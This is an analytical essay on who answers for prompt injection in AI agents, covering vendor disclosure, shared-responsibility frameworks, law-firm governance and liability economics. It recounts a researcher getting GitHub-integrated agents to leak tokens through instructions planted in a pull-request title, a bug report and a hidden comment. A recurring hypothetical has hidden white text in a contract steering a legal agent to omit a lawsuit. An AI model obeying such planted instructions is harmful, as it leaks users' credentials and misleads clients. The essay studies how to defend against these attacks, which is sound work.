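Amazon took a middle course with its coding tools by supplying a safeguard and leaving customers to decide whether to work in a way that used it. Its October 2025 bulletin on Amazon Q and Kiro listed the affected versions, so customers could find out whether they needed to update. The fixes, which added requests for confirmation, had been available since July and August. In Kiro, however, they applied only in "Supervised" mode, so programmers who chose the more independent "Autopilot" mode did not get the new check.

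Vendors were quieter about flaws in three agents for GitHub. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes how the researcher Aonan Guan made each agent reveal passwords or access tokens. Anthropic's agent reviewed proposed code changes for security problems, and Guan put a malicious instruction in the title of a proposed change. Google's agent followed text that Guan had labelled as trusted in a bug report. For Copilot, from Microsoft's GitHub, Guan hid the instruction in a comment that the web page did not display.

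Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity, paid Guan $100 in November 2025 and added a warning to its documentation. GitHub first called the Copilot problem a known issue that it could not reproduce, then paid $500 in March 2026. Google paid an undisclosed sum. None of the companies published an advisory or obtained a CVE, an identifier that security scanners use to find vulnerable software. Customers who had set their systems to stay on an older version might never learn that it was unsafe.

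The usual justification for this silence is that injection is a behaviour of the model rather than a mistake in the code, and that no update removes it completely. The Next Web accepts that there is no settled way to disclose such problems, but replies that a stolen token does the same damage however the thief got it. I find that convincing for these three agents. Even without a complete fix, an advisory can tell customers that an agent exposed their tokens, which versions did so, and what to change. Amazon had already published this kind of information about its own tools without claiming to have eliminated injection.

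The justification is stronger when a vendor has no particular version or setting to warn about. If an AI legal assistant follows one in 200 cleverly worded instructions, a CVE would give customers little to act on. They would learn more from a published success rate on contracts and a list of the kinds of hidden text the tool removes.

### Tables that assign the work

Three industry groups published shared responsibility models for AI or AI agents in May and June 2026, and the models differ in how widely they spread responsibility.

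The most detailed framework is the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards organisation OASIS. It divides an AI system into five layers: the business that uses it, the information it handles, the application, the platform it runs on, and the model. Organisations using the framework break each layer into components and name exactly one accountable party for each component. Others may do some of the work or support it, but the accountable party must make sure it gets done.

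CoSAI applies this framework to an injection that makes a customer-service chatbot reveal personal data. The model's developer is accountable for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting its known weaknesses. The platform provider has to isolate customers from one another, and the company that built the application has to check inputs and limit what the chatbot can access. The organisation that deployed it should have classified its data, decided what the chatbot could read and prepared for an incident. Under the framework, the parties ask at each layer whose control failed and who has to repair it, instead of having a single argument about fault.

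CoSAI makes developers accountable for resistance to injection, but their contracts do not. Anthropic's terms, for example, require the customer to check output and include no promise about resistance to injection. The two positions are compatible if "accountable" means having the task of prevention, because a developer can accept that task and still refuse to pay when prevention fails.

CoSAI's treatment of documents is more awkward for vendors. For a finished product that a customer uses online, such as Harvey, its table makes the application's developer accountable for the state of retrieved documents and the customer accountable for "user input". If the manufacturer's contracts in the data room are retrieved documents, CoSAI would hold Harvey accountable for them, but Harvey's own terms make the law firm cover claims that relate to them. If they are user input because the firm uploaded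 them, CoSAI and Harvey's terms agree. The contracts are plausibly both, since the lawyers upload them and the agent then searches them. The framework doesn't settle which row applies, so it leaves unclear whether Harvey or the law firm should have looked for the white text.

It also departs from its own rule of one accountable party. It calls responsibility for retrieved documents "shared" when a customer builds its own tool on a managed platform. At the highest levels of autonomy, the provider of the agent software and the developer of the application share accountability for what the agent does. Perhaps some tasks cannot sensibly have one owner, but each company is most likely to assume that the other has done the work when a task is shared.

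The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) extends an existing list of 247 security objectives to cover agents and divides the objectives among five roles in the supply chain. It adds an "Agent Owner", who bears "ultimate, non-delegable accountability" for everything the agent does, including work it passes to other agents. In the data-room case, the owner would most naturally be the law firm, which chose the agent and set it to work. This resembles the state bars' position that a lawyer cannot delegate professional duties to a machine. CoSAI's approach is more useful for finding what to fix, because knowing that the firm is ultimately accountable doesn't show whether the model, the text extraction or the review failed.

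The Frontier Model Forum's brief calls agent security a shared responsibility and describes what each group can do, but it doesn't name one accountable party for anything. Developers "have ongoing work to do" on injection, while deployers can limit an agent's access, validate its inputs and outputs, and keep logs. The permissions users grant determine how much damage is possible. Unlike CoSAI, the brief doesn't make developers answer for a model's susceptibility, which is unsurprising because the Forum's members are large developers.

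The brief warns that some people will approve an agent's requests without reading them, and that such requests can create "the illusion of oversight". The developers' terms nevertheless rely on customer review as the main protection against bad output. One of the brief's suggestions reflects its focus on data theft. It would prevent an agent from having access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with outsiders all at once. That would make it harder to steal the manufacturer's contracts, but an agent that cannot communicate with outsiders could still be manipulated into leaving a lawsuit out of a summary.

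None of these documents has legal force by itself. CoSAI says its framework does not define the consequences of a failure, and leaves liability and enforcement to regulation, contracts and company policy. It also says AWS had no published shared responsibility model for AI, although AWS had referred customers to models for Amazon Q and Kiro seven months earlier. Perhaps CoSAI did not count guidance for individual products, but customers would still have had to work out which document set out their responsibilities.

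A court could still use such a framework as evidence of what a careful company does. The client's expert might cite CoSAI to show that checking inputs was a recognised precaution by May 2026, and the firm's expert could reply that the framework assigned that task to the vendor. The table would carry much less weight in a dispute between the firm and the vendor, because Harvey's contract states that it is the entire agreement and that neither side relied on any promise outside it.

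CoSAI therefore advises organisations to write the assignments into their contracts. The law firm might need only one sentence, specifying that the tool will flag any text in an uploaded document that a human reader could not see. Harvey's existing warranty would then cover that specification, and the firm could claim breach of warranty if the tool missed the white text. It would still recover no more than the cap unless it had negotiated that as well.

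## Inside the firm: how security and governance teams divide the problem

A vendor's promise to flag hidden text does little good unless someone at the law firm receives the flags and knows how to respond. In a small practice, that person is probably the partner who bought the tool. In a large firm, several departments could do the job, and each can reasonably think another is responsible for it.

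### What each function watches for

The chief information security officer (CISO) protects the firm's systems and data by controlling access, looking for intrusions and stopping confidential files from leaving. An AI governance team, often part of a risk department, approves tools for particular uses and tests them for accuracy and bias. Legal and compliance staff interpret regulations, negotiate with vendors and handle claims. The business unit, here the lawyers who work on acquisitions, decides what the agent does and how much time to spend checking its work. The signing professional approves the result.

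| Function | What usually alerts it | What it would see in the data-room case |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Stolen data, malware, a strange login | A lawyer giving an ordinary file to an approved tool |
| AI governance | Poor test results, bias, an unapproved use | At most, one omission by an approved tool |
| Legal and compliance | A complaint or a regulator's letter | Nothing until the client complains |
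| Business unit | Late work, high costs, unhappy clients | A memo delivered on time |
| Signing partner | A statement that looks wrong | A memo in which every statement is correct |

A security analyst who saw the white text would recognise it as an attack, but has no reason to open the distribution agreement. The governance team might hear about the missing claim but, not knowing about the white text, take it for ordinary inaccuracy. If the tool normally leaves out 2% of disputes and the firm uses it on 1,000 disputes a year, the team expects about 20 omissions, so a twenty-first will not stand out.

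Wharton's article on the Lilli intrusion describes this as a shift in risk from data exposure to "decision integrity". *AI Prompt Injections*, the law firm Mintz's advice to employers, treats hidden text in CVs as a threat to both hiring decisions and cybersecurity. It recommends teaching recruiters when to escalate a suspicious file, but doesn't say which department should receive it.

### Whom the surveys name

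The main surveys ask who is responsible for AI governance, security or purchasing, or who is accountable for harm. None asks about work corrupted by an outsider. The surveys' sponsors also often have an interest in the answers.

ISACA (2026), a professional body for IT auditors and security staff, ran the largest of these surveys. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, produced its *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) with the governance software company Credo AI. Google paid for the survey in Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025) and helped write the questions. Schellman, which sells audits and certification, gives no sample size in *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026).

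| Survey | Respondents | Subject of the question | Main answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA | More than 3,400 people in audit, governance, security, privacy and technology | Who is ultimately responsible if AI causes harm or a serious error | Board or executives 28%; don't know 20%; chief information or technology officer 18%; CISO 13% |
| IAPP | More than 670 people in 45 countries, spring 2024 | Which function has primary responsibility for AI governance | Privacy 22%; legal and compliance 22%; IT 17%; security 5% |
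| Cloud Security Alliance | 300 IT and security professionals, summer 2025 | Who leads on protecting AI | Security team 53% |
| Schellman | Organisations, number not given | Who decides on buying and adopting AI | Chief information officer or head of IT 42%; chief data or AI officer 16%; chief executive 10% |

The surveys disagree most about security. Security Magazine reports a survey by the vendor Acuvity in which the chief information officer led AI security in 29% of enterprises and the CISO came fourth, with 14.5%. The Cloud Security Alliance's figure for security teams is much higher, at 53%. Part of the gap may come from the wording, since a security team can do the work while reporting to the chief information officer. The Alliance's respondents also worked in IT and security, and may have tended to credit their own departments.

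IAPP's results have a similar bias towards privacy, and they predate most firms' use of agents. Answers to a separate question were more even, with 57% saying privacy had taken on or would take on extra responsibility for AI governance, 55% saying legal, and 53% saying security (IAPP, 2025). Security therefore rarely leads AI governance but often has to help. AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?* puts the share of companies that give privacy primary responsibility much higher, at 67%. This looks like a misreading of IAPP's report, in which 67% is the share of respondents in privacy-led programmes who felt confident of complying with the EU's AI Act.

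ISACA's most common answer, the board, is less informative than it seems, because the word "ultimately" invites people to name whoever is at the top, and boards don't check suspicious contracts themselves. More worrying, a fifth of these specialists didn't know who would be responsible. 56% didn't know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 32% thought it could do so within an hour. KBI.Media's *AI Adoption Outpaces Governance and ROI, ISACA Research Find* reports that 39% of respondents in the full poll did not know whether a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI existed.

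The Cloud Security Alliance's survey question about risks comes closest to covering injected content. When asked for their top concern, 52% of respondents named data exposure, 12% named compromised model integrity, and 10% named data poisoning. Respondents may have had other concerns too, so this doesn't show that security teams ignore corrupted outputs. But a team that sets its priorities by these answers will first buy tools to detect stolen data.

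### What interviews add

Interviews suggest that the uncertainty extends to security teams' own use of AI. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with staff at security operations centres, which monitor organisations for attacks. Most were concerned about human governance, and security chiefs and managers in particular asked who controlled the use of language models. One manager asked, "If an LLM makes a mistake, who is responsible?" Another worry was that people stop reviewing a model's work after it has performed well for a while.

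Vishwarupe and Shadbolt (2026), in *To LLM, or Not to LLM*, interviewed 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies. Interviewees could usually fit a model into existing lines of accountability when they thought of it as a tool under a person's control. They hesitated when it seemed more like a teammate whose share of the decisions was unclear. An agent that searches a data room and decides what to report may be becoming more like that teammate, even though the firm's policy still calls it a tool.

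Finding a weakness also doesn't ensure that anyone fixes it. Companies use red teams, which attack a system to find its flaws. In ordinary cybersecurity, the red team has to demonstrate a flaw and argue that it matters, and the host organisation has to work with the team to fix it. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red teams often lack this arrangement.

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people involved in AI red teaming in China and found organisational resistance and inertia. They concentrated on harm to users, and excluded two red teamers who tested AI in textile factories because those two looked for substandard products. That limit was sensible for the study, but it leaves out bad work delivered to a customer, which is the kind of failure that matters here.

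### The standards each team follows

Security teams often organise their work around two documents. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, revised in 2024, groups that work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. ISO 27001, an international standard, requires an organisation to assess risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its information and to choose controls for them. Neither document mentions prompt injection. ISO's security vocabulary defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", so the CISO could treat a summary that omits a lawsuit as a security failure. But in practice, a security team would probably ask whether anyone had altered the firm's files without permission. Nobody had, because the distribution agreement was exactly as the seller uploaded it.

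AI governance teams also treat security and reliability as separate concerns. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) lists both among the desirable qualities of an AI system. A 2024 companion document on generative AI places direct and indirect prompt injection under "information security" and false output under "confabulation", its word for hallucination. A firm that assigns these headings to different teams will therefore have one team handling the attack and another handling the bad advice it produces.

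ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI, leaves more to the organisation. According to *The rise of AI accountability* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, it calls for accountable leaders, defined responsibilities and monitoring, but not a dedicated AI executive. BSI sells training in the standard. A firm could probably hold certificates for both ISO standards without having told anyone to look for hidden text, because it carries out its own risk assessments and might leave injection out of both. NIST has begun to bring the two fields together in a preliminary draft, dated December 2025, that applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI.

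### Three lines of control

Banks and many other companies divide risk management into "three lines". *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes the version that the Institute of Internal Auditors published in 2020. The first line provides the product or service and manages its risks. The second line gives the first expert help, and monitors and challenges it. The third line, internal audit, reports independently to the board.

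In a law firm, the acquisitions lawyers, including the partner who signs, would be the first line. Security, AI governance and compliance would mostly be in the second. Under this division, the partner could not say that hidden instructions were purely the security team's problem, but it would still be unclear which second-line team should warn the partner about them. Many law firms are partnerships with no internal audit department, so they would have to find a third line elsewhere.

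The model is popular, but there is little evidence that it reduces risk. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors, 75% said their organisation followed it, excluding those who had never heard of it. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it works to reduce risk. The closest evidence covers only internal audit. In a survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinationals in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but this doesn't show that losses fell.

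Critics also say the second line may see only what the first line chooses to show it. A law firm's governance team would have this problem if it judged the tool by tests on contracts that the acquisitions lawyers had selected, probably from past deals with honest sellers.

### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's government has published more specific, voluntary advice. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched the framework at Davos on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The country's media and technology regulator, IMDA, published a revised version in May, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework asks organisations to limit risks before deployment, make people accountable, add technical controls, and prepare users to do their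 part.

The framework gives an example of how an organisation can divide the work. Leaders decide what agents may do and which data they may use. Product teams build, test and monitor them. Cybersecurity teams set basic protections, look for ways an attacker could get in, and run red-team exercises. Users follow the policies and report problems. Injection would mostly fall to the cybersecurity team, because the framework discusses it largely as a way to steal or manipulate data. A missing lawsuit fits better under "erroneous actions", which the framework illustrates with wrong appointments and flawed code. Such errors would first reach the product team or a user.

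The framework's risk factors also need care. The data-room agent would score high on three, because legal work tolerates few errors, the documents are confidential, and outsiders wrote them. It would score low on scope of action, since it only reads files. But the agent can still change what the client pays for the manufacturer, even though, according to the framework, an agent with read-only access to a database cannot change that database.

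A case study from PwC Singapore comes closest to professional advice. PwC built a system of three agents to draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" is accountable for responsible use and human oversight. A technology risk team advises on controls, the developers maintain the protections, and subject specialists check each draft for accuracy and completeness. The case study gives no figures on errors caught or missed.

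The framework also suggests measuring the reviewers. If a partner almost never changes a draft, or approves each one within a minute, the review may have become a formality. A low rate of changes could also mean the drafts are good, so the firm would need to test the partner with a few drafts that have known omissions to tell the difference.

### The same failure at two firms

Ash and Birch are two invented law firms that use the same tool. At Ash, security, governance and the acquisitions group each look after their own part. Birch divides the work the same way but has also named one senior lawyer to answer for corrupted work, with power to suspend the tool and a budget for repairs. Each firm receives the seller's data room, misses the distributor's claim and sends its client the same memo. Each client loses $2 million because neither firm had a program to screen material before it reached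 the agent, and appointing a responsible lawyer did not by itself add one.

The partner hears about the problem first, when the client calls about the distributor. At Ash, the partner opens the litigation folder, finds the claim and concludes that the review was careless. The governance team records an omission, and nobody tells the security team because no data has left the firm. Birch requires the partner to report any serious error in AI-assisted work to the owner, who has someone check the source documents for hidden text. That person finds the instruction in the distribution agreement, and the owner saves the files and logs and asks the vendor to preserve the model version.

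Three groups at Ash could stop the tool, but none does. Security can block it within minutes but sees no intrusion. Governance can withdraw its approval, but its committee meets monthly and one omission is within the normal range. The acquisitions lawyers could stop using it but don't know that they should. Birch's owner suspends the tool that afternoon for documents written by the other side and allows other uses.

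Both firms have to tell the client, because the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 481 says a lawyer must inform a current client of a material error, though not a former client if the lawyer discovers the error after the work has ended. At each firm, the partner and the general counsel would normally handle this, and the general counsel would also notify the insurer. Ash can tell the client only that it missed a claim, while Birch can add that someone planted an instruction in the seller's documents, which might give the client a fraud claim against the seller. Birch also has grounds to ask whether the vendor broke its warranty, which Ash would not think to ask.

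To fix the problem, the firm should check earlier work for similar omissions and screen future documents. If the tool has handled 40 recent data rooms, and listing the disputes in each takes $3,000 of a junior lawyer's time, checking the earlier work costs $120,000. Screening 200 deals a year at the hypothetical price of $1,500 per deal used earlier would cost $300,000.

Ash does neither, because it doesn't know about the white text. Even if it did, its departments might argue over who should pay. Among IAPP's respondents whose privacy or legal teams led AI governance, 66% reported a governance budget below $100,000, which would pay for screening at most 66 deals. The security team could say that the firm's systems were never in danger. The acquisitions group would gain most from screening but might regard it as an IT expense. Birch's owner can avoid that argument by charging the $1,500 screening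 cost to each deal.

Birch does better partly because, in the example, its named owner has authority, money and a rule for reporting errors. Without those, the owner would be little more than someone to blame. Ash could also catch the injection by adopting the reporting rule, without reorganizing its departments.

### Separate teams or one owner

The best argument for separate teams is independence. In Schellman's survey, the head of IT often chose the AI tools, and Schellman argues that the same person usually answers for any failure. That gives them a reason to rate their own purchase as low-risk. If Birch's owner had bought the tool, they might have been slower to suspend it.

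Expertise is another reason. Security staff know how attackers hide text and how to preserve evidence, but they can't judge whether a memo fully describes a manufacturer's liabilities. An acquisitions lawyer can, but may not know how the tool extracts text from a file. Few people have both skills. In IAPP's survey, 49% named a lack of understanding of AI as an obstacle to governing it.

The argument for one owner is that somebody has to combine the two halves of the evidence. Schuett quotes a common criticism of the three lines, that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Deloitte observes that a CISO now has to work across decisions the CISO doesn't own, which is difficult without authority over the people who make them. CoSAI's rule that each component must have one accountable party rests on similar reasoning.

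Nobody has shown that either arrangement prevents more failures. BSI found little evidence that any one model of AI governance consistently outperforms the others, and the choice often depends on who already holds power in the company. The two arguments can both be right, because a firm can name one owner for a type of failure without merging the departments that help prevent it. Schellman recommends a similar arrangement, in which one accountable executive takes advice from security, legal, procurement and the people who use the tool.

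The person responsible for the risk of corrupted advice should probably come from the side of the firm that does the professional work. The harm is a bad memo, and a senior acquisitions lawyer is more likely than a CISO to hear about one. Security should still design the screening, and someone who did not buy the tool should check that it works.

Small firms have less choice about how to divide the work. BSI reports that 34% of large enterprises have an AI governance programme, compared with 16% of small and medium-sized ones. In a five-lawyer practice, the same partner may buy the tool, use it, sign the memo and take the client's call. Ownership is clear, but the partner has no security team to ask about hidden text and must rely on whatever screening the vendor has built.

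## Does liability change behaviour? Economic theory and evidence from payments

A small practice that relies on its vendor to screen for injected content needs the vendor to have a reason to build that screening. Liability could provide one, since a vendor that expects to pay for corrupted work can save money by preventing it. Economists and lawyers have worked out when liability should have this effect, and changes in who pays for payment fraud offer some evidence of whether it does.

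### The cheapest cost avoider

In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) took economic efficiency to mean the lowest sum of the harm from accidents and the expense of avoiding them. For accidents and pollution, this suggests that the party that can avoid the harm most cheaply, called the cheapest cost avoider, should pay for it, even if that party did nothing wrong. If nobody knows who the cheapest cost avoider is, Calabresi and Melamed would put the cost on whoever can most easily pay that party to act.

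In the data-room case, for example, the expected loss from injection is $10,000 a deal under the invented figures used earlier for the Hand formula, and the law firm could remove 80% of it by spending $1,500 on screening. Suppose the vendor could remove the same share for $500 a deal, because it writes the software once and spreads the cost over all its customers.

| Who screens | Cost of screening | Expected loss left | Total cost |
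|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Firm | $1,500 | $2,000 | $3,500 |
| Vendor | $500 | $2,000 | $2,500 |
| Both, if they catch the same attacks | $2,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| Both, if they miss attacks independently | $2,000 | $400 | $2,400 |

The vendor is the cheapest cost avoider, by $1,000 a deal, but the last row shows that it may be best for both the vendor and the firm to screen. If each independently misses a fifth of the attacks, only 4% get past both, and the firm's screening is worth $1,600 even after the vendor has screened.

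*Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) therefore applies the idea only where one party's care makes the other's pointless. Two filters for white text probably meet that condition, but a filter and a junior lawyer's list of disputes do not, because the list also catches ordinary omissions. The rest of the example assumes that the two screens catch the same attacks.

### What each party would build

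If the vendor bears the loss, it will spend $500 on screening to avoid $8,000 of expected liability. In a competitive market it will add about $2,500 to its price to cover the screening and the remaining losses. The firm then has no reason to do its own screening.

If the firm bears the loss but can see how well the vendor screens, the result is the same. The firm would pay the vendor up to $1,500 for screening, because doing its own would cost that much, and the vendor would accept anything above $500. A deal would save them $1,000 between them, so they should reach one.

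The result changes if the firm cannot tell which vendors really screen. Suppose it thinks that half of those who claim to do so are telling the truth. If it relies on the claim, its expected loss is:

0.5 × $2,000 + 0.5 × $10,000 = $6,000

The firm can reduce its total cost to $3,500 by doing its own screening, so it will do that and pay nothing extra for the vendor's. The vendor therefore could not recover the $500 it would spend on building the screening feature, and doesn't build it. Even if the vendor offered the feature for free, the firm would have to be more than 81% sure of the vendor's claim to rely on it.

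Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, reached a similar result for restaurants that are not liable for food poisoning. If diners know the average risk but not the risk at each restaurant, a restaurant with a cleaner kitchen cannot charge more, so restaurants take too little care. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) explains bad security products in the same way, using Akerlof's example of used cars. In his example, half the cars are worth $3,000 and half $1,000, but buyers cannot tell them apart and offer $2,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so only the bad ones stay on the market.

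### When a contract would correct the allocation

Calabresi and Melamed accept that bargaining would lead to an efficient result under any initial rule if there were no transaction costs, a condition they define broadly to include perfect knowledge and no obstacles to negotiation. A large law firm may come close to meeting this condition for instructions hidden in white text. It could put hidden sentences in 50 dummy contracts, run them through an AI tool and refuse to buy the tool if it missed them. The firm would learn much less from this test about instructions that nobody has thought of yet, and a five-lawyer practice might be unable to negotiate even if it ran the same test.

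Shavell also mentions that customers who realise they can't judge a risk may insist on a guarantee, which gives the seller a reason to reduce the risk. The standard terms of AI companies mostly disclaim accuracy and cap liability instead.

A vendor whose liability is capped may still have an incentive to screen. Harvey's published terms allow a customer to recover at least $250,000 if its claim succeeds and its loss is that large. With a 0.5% chance of a $2 million loss on each deal, a vendor with a $250,000 cap would expect to pay $1,250 a deal without screening and $250 with it. That saves $1,000, twice the $500 cost of screening, if the customer wins every claim. If the customer wins fewer than half, the saving is less than $500 and the vendor does better by not screening. A success rate below half is quite plausible, because the customer would have to prove a breach and overcome the exclusion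 of economic losses. These obstacles could therefore matter more than the cap.

### Taking care and using the tool less

Liability also affects how often people do something risky. Under negligence, someone who takes due care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. In Shavell's example, motorists therefore drive carefully but too often, because they ignore the danger each extra journey creates for pedestrians. Strict liability makes them pay for any harm they cause, so they give up journeys worth less to them than the expected harm.

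Suppose the agent saves $3,000 of lawyers' time on a deal and the firm spends $1,500 screening the documents. Under negligence, the firm gains $1,500 by using the agent, but its client faces $2,000 of expected loss. Together they are $500 worse off than if the lawyers had read the documents themselves. Strict liability would lead the firm to stop using the agent on such deals. But if the vendor did the screening for $500, the total cost would be $2,500 and the agent would be worth using.

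A client who understood the risk could also solve this problem by choosing another firm or demanding a lower fee. Shavell finds that a negligence rule works well when customers judge the risk correctly. Few clients are likely to do so here, because nobody has measured how often injections corrupt due diligence.

These results depend on Shavell's simplifying assumptions that the parties care only about average gains and losses, the legal system costs nothing to run, and courts can recognise due care. He also proved that when injurers and victims both affect the risk, no rule based on their care and the harm leads both to choose the right amount of activity. For that, each would have to bear the whole loss, which is impossible if one compensates the other.

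### When security depends on several parties

The economist Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, modelled a system that several people can make more reliable. Party i puts in effort x_i, at a cost of c_i per unit, and gains v_i if the system works. With two parties, the expected payoff to each is:

P(F(x₁, x₂))v_i − c_i x_i

P is the probability that the system works, and F describes how the two efforts combine. Varian considers three possibilities:

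| Case | F | Varian's example |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | x₁ + x₂ | A city wall whose strength depends on all its builders' work |
| Weakest link | The smaller of x₁ and x₂ | A wall that is only as good as its lowest point |
| Best shot | The larger of x₁ and x₂ | Several walls, of which only the highest matters |

When security depends on total effort, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the other contributes nothing. That party does too little because it ignores the other's benefit, and it may also be the one with the higher screening cost. Suppose injection costs the firm $10,000 a deal in expected losses and the vendor $200 in lost reputation. The firm's ratio is 10,000 ÷ 1,500, or about 6.7, and the vendor's is 200 ÷ 500, or 0.4. The firm therefore does the screening, at three times the vendor's cost.

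Varian's remedy is to charge the party with the lower cost for the other's loss whenever the system fails. If that is party 1, it chooses its effort so that:

(v₁ + v₂)P′ = c₁

P′ is the increase in reliability from a little more effort. Party 1 now counts both parties' benefits, as a planner seeking the best overall result would. This supports making the cheapest cost avoider liable, but Varian warns that the rule is correct only in special cases, such as total effort.

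Strict liability does not generally work in the weakest-link case. Screening for white text fails if the vendor's software misses the text or if nobody at the firm reads the flags. If the vendor had to pay for all losses, the firm would have no reason to read them. Varian shows that a negligence rule can work if the court sets a standard of care for each party and makes anyone who falls short pay.

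Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa argue that two parties who don't know each other's costs will both take too little care, a problem they call a "tragedy of common safety". Neither can predict which of them a court will call the cheapest avoider, and each one's care also protects the other from liability. Their main examples involve strangers who can't agree in advance, such as two drivers about to collide. The argument therefore fits the firm and the model's developer, who may never deal with each other, better than the firm and its vendor, who can use their contract to assign the job of prevention.

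### Recent work on liability for AI

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (October 2026) presents an economic model of a company that provides an AI model and the businesses that build products on it. Making the provider liable encourages safety spending because accidents cost more, but it also lowers everyone's profits, which limits what they can invest. Which effect is larger depends on the nature of the safety costs. In one version, the provider recovers the cost of its liability through higher access fees, and neither safety spending nor profits change.

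Proposals to make developers pay could have the same problem. If the developer charges every vendor the same higher fee, a vendor gains nothing by adding a filter for hidden text. A discount for vendors that pass a test would give them a reason to add one, but the developer would need a way to measure the difference between vendors.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the economics of accident law to the layers of an agent. It argues that any party that bears none of the losses will invest too little in preventing them. At present, the person who gives the final approval is liable, but whoever designed the faulty retrieval or memory system is not. In the data-room case, this means the partner is liable, but not the programmer who decided how the tool extracts text. The argument is sound as theory, but it does not show how much more vendors would spend on prevention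 if they were liable.

### Cash machines in the United States and Britain

Anderson argued in 2001 that security tends to fail when those who could protect a system don't suffer from its failures. His opening example was cash machines. American banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless, and fraud became widespread. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security.

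In *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, Anderson (1993) considered false claims by customers, the obvious objection to the American rule, a minor expense. He cites an estimate that they cost the average American bank about $15,000 a year.

His British cases suggest that the rule also limited what banks learned about their own security, because a bank that rejected complaints was discarding evidence. In Hastings, a bank clerk issued an extra card for a customer's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200 each. The bank did not believe the customer, and the theft came to light only because the clerk confessed. English banks argued that disputed withdrawals near a customer's home must be the customer's fault, because a computer fault would produce them all over the country. But thefts by local bank staff also produce withdrawals near the customer's home.

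This comparison between countries has no figures from before and after a rule change, and the banks also differed in other ways. Italy, for example, had the worst card forgery, with losses of almost 0.5% of cash-machine turnover, which Anderson attributed to fake machines and real ones that worked offline. He was also advising customers suing British banks. The detailed cases are good evidence that those banks ignored warnings, but weaker evidence that liability explains the whole difference in fraud.

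### The American switch to chip cards

In October 2015, the main American card networks changed who paid when someone used a counterfeit card in a shop. The card's issuer had usually borne the loss, but now the shop generally bore it if the customer's card had a chip and the shop's terminal could not read it. Much like a negligence rule, this placed the loss on the party that had failed to adopt the safer technology.

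According to Federal Reserve figures, in-person card fraud fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while fraud in remote purchases, which the chip did not protect, rose from about $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Online shopping was growing anyway, so probably only some of that increase was fraud that moved from shops. Issuers were also sending out chip cards before the deadline, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the liability rule from the spread of the technology. Still, total fraud rose, and injection attacks could shift in a similar way. Attackers could respond to a filter for white text by writing plausible falsehoods in ordinary type.

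### Britain's rule for tricked payers

Britain's more recent change concerns authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse eligible victims. The sender's firm and the recipient's firm each pay half, up to a total of £85,000, according to Payment Expert (2025). Only ten firms had signed the earlier voluntary code, but 60 reimbursed victims in the first three months of the new rule.

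The consultancy Frontier Economics found in *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* that losses on Faster Payments, Britain's main system for instant transfers, fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. The share of losses reimbursed rose from 54% to 65%, and firms reported stronger controls on both outgoing and incoming payments. A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026) reports about 35,000 fewer scams and no evidence of significant moral hazard, in which customers take less care because they expect refunds.

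Losses were already falling, however. They were £145 million in the first half of 2024, 18% less than a year earlier, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams performance report* (2026). In October 2023 the regulator had also begun to publish each large firm's record, as Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) notes, so firms had reputations to protect before the new rule took effect. The firms that had previously had the most fraud improved the most. Liability could explain that, but so could embarrassment at the published figures or a return to normal after a bad year.

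Frontier Economics calls the reimbursement rule a key driver of the fall. That seems reasonable, because firms told Frontier they had invested in response to the rule, but the earlier decline makes it risky to credit the rule with the full 21%. The evaluation covers only the first year, and in *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* the regulator warns that criminals are adapting.

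Splitting liability equally between firm and vendor can leave neither with enough reason to prevent a loss. *The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers' Liability* (2014) argues that dividing liability in proportion to each party's contribution can encourage free riding. Suppose a smaller deal has an expected loss of $1,000, and the vendor could build screening for $500 that would prevent $800 of it. The screening is worth building, but a vendor that bears half the loss would save only $400, so it won't build it. The firm won't screen either, because its screening would cost more than the entire loss. Banks have a better reason to share liability, because the sender's bank and the recipient's bank see different accounts and can catch different signs of fraud.

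### Losses that nobody discovers

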